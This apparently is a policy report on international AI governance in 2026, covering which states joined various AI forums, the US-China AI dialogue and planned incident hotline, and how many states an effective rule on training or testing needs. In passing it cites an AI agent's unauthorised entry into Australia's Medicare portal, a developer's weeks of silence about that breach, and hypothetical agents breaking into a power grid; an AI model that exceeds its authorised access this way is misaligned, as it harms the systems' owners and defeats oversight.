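| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Seven groups of themes, including safety and capacity | The General Assembly, which opened it to all states | 111 newcomers, by Guterres's count | No state excluded |
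| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Cooperation and shared benefit | China proposed it and states signed up | 29 countries | G7, EU members, India |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Loss of control and misuse | Norway and Finland, then open to any leader | 20 countries at launch, 32 by November | United States, China |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Loss of control and misuse | France, then open to others | 6 countries | United States, China, Britain, Japan |

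### Does framing decide who takes part?

The table shows the pattern that critics describe. The network of institutes and the Paris Call are the smallest forums listed, and both focus on testing frontier models. The two largest groups of signatories signed texts on access and development.

The best comparison is France, which hosted both kinds of meeting under the same president, so the choice of host cannot explain the difference in participation. Its 2025 summit on access and public benefit drew participants from over 100 countries, and about 60 countries signed. Its 2026 meeting on safety drew about 50 people, and six countries signed.

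It still doesn't prove that framing made the difference. The 2025 summit was a large public event that France had prepared for months, whereas the 2026 meeting was short and grew out of G7 talks. The 2026 signatories also promised more, since clearer liability for cross-border damage would require new law, while a government can endorse narrower digital divides without changing anything. And the Paris Call was less than a month old in early December, so its list of signatories may grow, as the Norwegian and Finnish one did.

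A forum's size is only loosely related to its subject. The Shanghai organisation, which emphasises shared benefit, has 29 founders, while the Bletchley declaration on frontier safety had 28 signatories. A small developing state hosted the November summit in Bridgetown, which also had "safety" in its title. A safety forum can evidently include a broad range of countries if its organisers want it to.

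#### Countries that joined both sides

Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the appeal on frontier AI at launch, two months after founding the Shanghai body. Their participation in both suggests that framing did not decide who joined.

An overlap of three governments is about what chance would produce. If 20 of the UN's 193 members had signed the appeal at random and 29 had joined the Shanghai body at random, we would expect 20 × 29 ÷ 193, or about three, to do both. But governments don't sign at random, and many never sign anything about AI. If only 100 governments were realistic candidates for either list, the expected overlap would be about six, and three would look a little low. The overlap therefore rules out the strong claim that framing decides who takes part, but framing could still have a modest influence on which side a government joins.

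Kenya is the clearest case of a country included under both framings. It attended the Bletchley summit, helped found the network of AI safety institutes, joined the Shanghai body and signed the frontier appeal. A government that wants AI investment, a say in testing and good relations with every large power has reasons to take part in all of these, whatever problem each puts first.

#### Countries that broke the pattern

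If the framing led to a forum built around frontier developers, the United States and China would have to be at its centre. Neither country signed the frontier appeal or the Paris Call.

The American position has changed more with the government than with the subject under discussion. Under President Biden, the United States signed the safety declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. Under President Trump, it refused to sign the Paris text on access in 2025, endorsed the New Delhi text on access in 2026, and rejected global control of AI the day after the frontier appeal was published. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes Canada's signature against that background.

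Britain fits the claim just as poorly. It started the safety summits and has asked for a single set of global standards, but it was missing from the frontier appeal in late September and from the first signatories of the Paris Call. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, did attend Macron's meeting, and Libnanews reports that he wants to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He may prefer to save any British initiative for then, but either way, Britain's absence can't be due to a lack of interest in safety.

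#### Rivalry

Rivalry between the United States and China explains some of the lists better. No G7 country joined the body in Shanghai, although several had signed the Paris summit's text on access, as had China. Those signatories evidently objected to something other than the subject, most likely the body's Chinese headquarters.

Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, AI technology and critical raw materials, divides countries in a similar way. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* lists Australia, Finland, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, the Philippines and Qatar among its 14 members. None of those eight founded the Shanghai body. Because Pax Silica is about supply chains, a dispute over whether rogue AI or poor countries' access comes first can't explain the split.

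Rivalry doesn't explain everything, because Norway and Finland belong to the US-led group and still launched an appeal that the United States would not sign. They also tried to avoid alienating either power. According to DCNews, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN, but wanted to leave the options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN label. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject because he considered them more focused.

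#### Money for travel

Some countries may miss meetings because they can't afford to go. Suppose it costs $10,000 to send two officials abroad for a few days. Attending meetings in New Delhi, Geneva, Shanghai, New York and Bridgetown in 2026 would then have cost a ministry $50,000, enough in many countries to pay an engineer for several years. The General Assembly left travel support for the Global Dialogue to voluntary donors, so a poor country's attendance may depend on whether a rich country pays for its travel.

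Rich hosts can shape a meeting while still inviting everyone, by choosing whose travel to pay for. If France invites two countries but pays for only one delegation, only that delegation comes. Hosts and donors could make this easy to check by publishing whose travel they pay for.

Travel costs explain much less about who signed. A president can sign an appeal from home, and participants could join Macron's meeting by video. Yet only 20 countries signed the frontier appeal at launch. Most of the others may have heard about it too late, lacked anyone to assess the text, or wanted to avoid annoying the US government.

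#### Civil groups and companies

Framing seems to matter more for civil groups than for states. During the Bletchley summit, most of the civil groups that had come for it met in London instead. In Paris in 2026, three of the four civil signatories worked on AI safety and none came from the Global South. Organizers of a meeting about frontier models will naturally want people who know how to test them, and most of them work in a few rich countries. But two meetings are a small sample, and the hosts chose the guests at both.

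Companies sometimes join where their governments won't. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call without the United States, and Zhipu AI had earlier made safety commitments in Seoul without China. For tests and incident reports, this may matter more than another government's signature, because the companies hold the models. But a forum can reach an American developer without giving people outside the United States any more influence over the American government, which could still order the developer to cut off their access.

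### Attendance and influence

Being included gives a country little say if others have already written the text. Norway and Finland drafted their appeal before most of the other leaders signed it. Kenya and South Africa may have asked for the sentence about access for every region, or Norway may have added it to attract them. Earlier drafts would show which happened, but the organisers have published only the final version.

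When every country takes part in a meeting, each has little influence. If the Global Dialogue ran for six hours on each of its two days and only governments spoke, each of the 193 UN members would get less than four minutes. The co-chairs then decide what goes into the summary, so a friendly co-chair may help one of the 111 newcomers more than a good speech would.

Countries can also attend summits for other purposes. Canada's prime minister mostly used the 2025 Paris summit to promote his country as a place to do AI business, according to ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). Canada signed the frontier appeal the following year. But when reporters asked its AI minister whether Canada was taking a leading role in those international efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation and Canada's funding for Bengio's research, Karadeglija reports.

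ICT4Peace warns that states may avoid the Council of Europe's AI convention if they see it as the product of a "closed shop" and had no chance to affect the outcome. Such a convention can stay open for signature for years and still attract few countries from outside the original group. The Paris Call has the same problem, since later supporters can only sign on to commitments that have already been set.

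Governments that did not sign the Paris Call can also have influence. The United States did not sign, but its Treasury secretary attended the meeting, and any developer that promises to give outside evaluators access still has to obey American export controls. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did not sign either, but argued at the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

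The people who design the tests may have the most influence. The Paris Call's signatories plan to base their common framework on the work of the network of institutes, so the network's ten members, of which Kenya is the only African country, will have done much of the thinking about what counts as dangerous and how to measure it. If the framework spreads, a ministry in Ghana or Barbados could receive full test results for every frontier model, in a standard format, without having helped choose any of the test questions.

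## How many states an effective rule needs

Whether a rule works depends on how much of the danger starts in places the rule covers, so for some dangers a few states might be enough. Critics of small forums often treat unfairness and ineffectiveness as a single problem. Leaving Ghana out of the choice of test questions, for example, may be unfair, but the tests could still catch a dangerous model.

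### The case for a small group

Training a frontier model takes advanced chips, large data centres and a skilled company, and a few places supply nearly all of these. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, sells. American companies own the largest cloud services, and American organisations have built most frontier models. If the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands enforced the same rule, it would cover most organisations that can train a frontier model and most of the chips that anyone else could buy. China is very unlikely to sign a treaty alongside Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory, but the United States could bind Taiwanese factories through conditions on the American technology they use.

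Small groups also agree faster. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a draft, whatever the others do. Two governments will both accept it about 90% of the time, 20 will all accept it about 36% of the time, and all 193 UN members will almost never accept it. A treaty can take effect without all of them, but a forum that works by consensus can't adopt one if any member objects.

A treaty that starts with few members can gain many later. Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Two dozen countries signed it on the first day in 1987, and every UN member has now joined. It restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later gained a fund to help poorer members comply. However, industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, while a company told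 not to train a frontier model has nothing similar to sell.

### The talks between the United States and China

The smallest group that could matter is the United States and China, whose officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. But the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) also lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, so the mismatch may have been smaller.

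The US and Chinese governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. Attaching the AI dialogue to the trade talks gives it senior negotiators and regular meetings, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt it.

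#### Two versions of the September agreement

Each government published its own account of Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In the White House version, the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council wrote "AI" throughout and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026".

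The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI, for "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording. The difference probably matters little, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But it could matter if officials later read the term in its usual sense of AI much smarter than people, because the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal would not count as SI.

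Neither passage defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would be on each end of the line.

#### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule. Bessent's department was therefore working on both the cooperation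 and the restrictions in the same month.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua reported Xi telling Trump that the two countries should keep AI "under human control", but the line quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) doesn't mention the military. An oral promise may still restrain the two presidents, but their successors could easily deny that it exists.

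It is unclear whether the planned session of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, there was still no public confirmation that the session had happened. Trump and Xi were then days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen, so the White House could argue that an exchange happened on time, but a conversation between presidents doesn't settle how a hotline works.

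#### What the channel would need

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need technical staff to run the channel and a common threshold for notifying each other. If an American company keeps an incident to itself for weeks, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach, American officials have nothing to pass on to Beijing. None of the four terms of the White House accord requires companies to report incidents to the government.

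The threshold for reporting an incident matters just as much. Triolo expects that unauthorised access by an AI agent could trigger a notice, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would count under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, said the November session should settle what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report it, and what happens if one fails to. These are the right questions, but there is no sign that the two governments have answered them.

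A channel between Washington and Beijing may be most useful for preventing a misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Only those two states would need to take part. But two of the 2026 cases affected systems in Australia and Germany, and the channel would not have warned either country.

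A more ambitious agreement looks distant. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States must be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. If the United States always wants a larger lead, a slowdown may never come, however few governments have to agree to it. Negotiation is simpler with only two parties, but these two have the most to lose if the other cheats.

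### Why a few states might not be enough

The November rule on remote access shows how easily companies can use computing power in other countries. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. If the United States and China limited AI training only within their own territory, companies would have a reason to train in a third country. The two governments could also apply the limit to their companies abroad, but it would still miss a new Malaysian company founded by engineers who had left China.

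Someone also has to inspect a Malaysian data centre, and officials who had no part in writing the limit might delay visits or warn the owner in advance. The club could threaten to stop selling chips to Malaysia, though this threat weakens as more countries learn to make them.

AI can harm people anywhere, which is a good reason to give people everywhere a say in the rules. People also argue that many states must join for this reason, but it is a weaker reason to think those states could prevent the harm. A rogue agent trained in California could harm people in Barbados, but Barbados would do almost nothing to prevent this by signing a limit on training.

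Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman have written that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". For countries, this claim exaggerates the problem today, because a badly governed country with no large data centres can't train a frontier model. The claim becomes more accurate as training gets cheaper and open-weight models improve.

### How much influence the Global South has

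*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) uses that quotation to open its argument that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. Three of its four claims are about how developers build models, and the fourth is about diplomacy.

Abungu and colleagues first argue that developers might train dangerous AI in the Global South. By 2023 India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and the fastest ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there over ten years. Land in the Global South is often cheaper, and governments eager for investment may offer tax breaks. Some of the evidence is weak. The paper suggests that an Amazon site in South Africa passes its 10-megawatt minimum because a 10-megawatt solar farm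 serves the site, but the solar farm's capacity doesn't show how much power the computers use.

The gigawatt plans are much stronger evidence, and India could require anyone who uses such a site to report large training runs. But the United States could require the same of Amazon and Microsoft, wherever their sites are. India's cooperation matters most when the site's owner is Indian or comes from another country outside the club.

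In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to train the model further. The second claim is that governments in the Global South could set conditions on this rating work if the method stays important and the work stays in their countries. This is the weakest of the four claims, because a company that disliked Kenya's conditions could hire raters in another country or have AI do more of the rating.

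Third, people in these countries could fine-tune an open model to make it more dangerous. This argument is stronger now than in 2023, because by July 2026 the best open models were only months behind the closed ones. It also adds the most countries to the list, since fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. But a government that signs a treaty won't necessarily notice a small group fine-tuning a model on rented machines. A rule on which models developers may publish would do more, and it would need agreement only from the states where those developers work.

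The fourth claim is that developing countries have long helped to write and use international rules, partly by changing what other negotiators consider reasonable. In climate talks they argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and in disputes over patents they argued that public health should come first. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. The countries might then oppose limits on it, and the African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan read already lean that way.

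This influence depends on where the negotiations take place. India can hold up a text at the UN, but not a deal between Washington and Beijing. Together, the claims make a good case that any agreement on training should include India, Brazil, Singapore and other countries with large data centres or skilled engineers, but they don't show that it needs all 193 UN members.

### When a club stops being enough

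In an invented example, the world has 1,000 units of computing power for training frontier AI, and rules adopted by a club of states cover 95% of it. Training a dangerous system takes 600 units at first, but better methods halve the amount needed every year. The share outside the rules grows by one percentage point a year as some companies relocate. For simplicity, the world total stays the same.

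| Year | Club's share | Units outside the club | Units needed for a dangerous system | Could outsiders build it together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 50 | 600 | No |
| 1 | 94% | 60 | 300 | No |
| 2 | 93% | 70 | 150 | No |
| 3 | 92% | 80 | 75 | Yes |
| 4 | 91% | 90 | 38 | Yes |

The club falls short in year 3, even though it still covers 92% of the world's computing power. If the cost fell to a third each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the club would fall short in year 2.

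Outsiders probably wouldn't pool all their computing power. If the largest of them held a quarter of it, that outsider could build the system alone in year 5. If the club recruited enough members to keep outsiders down to 1% of computing power from the start, they would have only 10 units and couldn't build the system until year 6, about three years later than without the recruiting.

Recruiting more states also helps less over time. By year 9 a dangerous system would need little more than one unit, which a group could hide inside a member state. Even a universal treaty would then depend on whether governments could find such a group or defend themselves against what it built. A club that covers 95% today is still useful, provided its members use the time to develop those defences.

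A rule's effectiveness also depends on which states leave. If a member with 60% of the computing power left in the first year, it could build the system by itself. The remaining 190 states would then control less of the danger than that member could by restraining its own companies.

### Effectiveness and legitimacy

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a limit on AI training and refused to sell chips to any country that rejected it. If the limit worked, people in Ghana would be safer, but a Ghanaian university might lose access to chips under a rule that no Ghanaian minister could change. The deal would be effective, but its legitimacy would be in doubt. Legitimacy here means that the people a rule binds have good reason to accept the authority of those who made it.

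The United States and China can restrain their own companies without anyone's permission since, as supporters of the deal could argue, they don't need permission to stop endangering the world. But they do need it for the part of the deal that restrains Ghana, because the more a small group controls outsiders to make its rule work, the more it owes them a say in that rule.

The UN Security Council drew a similar complaint in 2004, when its 15 members required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The Council had the legal power to do this, because states accept its authority when they join the UN, but some governments objected that it was acting as a legislature. A Council resolution on AI could extend an agreement between the US and China to every country within days, but it would probably meet the same objection.

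Including every government doesn't guarantee legitimacy either, since some of them give their own citizens no say, and it doesn't make a rule effective.

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI governance and said the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Two states could start quickly and let others join later. If their agreement lapsed after, say, three years unless a wider group renewed it, the latecomers would have some power to bargain over the founders' terms. Washington and Beijing might refuse such a clause for that reason.

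### Which states each rule needs

| Rule | States it needs in order to work | Effect if one stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Those that host frontier developers | A missing host leaves its models untested |
| Limits on training | All those with enough computing power, a number that grows | Developers may move there |
| Incident reports | Those that host developers, plus any that want warnings | A missing host hides its incidents, while any other state mostly harms itself |
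| Benefit sharing | Those with money, chips or models, plus the recipients | A missing donor leaves more for the others to pay |
| Liability | The developer's home state and the victim's | Victims may be unable to collect |

Rules that require testing of AI systems need the fewest member states. If the United States and China required good tests, people in Ghana would benefit without their government signing anything. The testers would still need outside help to find faults in how the systems handle Yoruba or Hausa, but a country can supply test questions without joining a treaty.

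Incident reporting can begin with two states and improve with each one that joins. States that host frontier developers must make those companies report incidents. Other states need only an office that can receive a warning and act on it, though many poor countries would need help to set one up.

Benefit sharing is harder to start with only a few states. If 30 donors split a $3 billion fund equally, each pays $100 million. If ten of them drop out, the rest have to pay $150 million each, and some of those may leave too. A promise that takes effect only once enough donors have signed would reduce this problem.

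Liability can work between just two states. Barbados could recover money from a company in California without China's signature or a UN vote, but only if American courts heard its claim or enforced a Barbadian judgment. Arranging this pair by pair would be slow. If five states hosted all the frontier developers, they would need 940 treaties with the UN's other 188 members. A single treaty would avoid most of that work, and could take effect once one host and one other state had joined.
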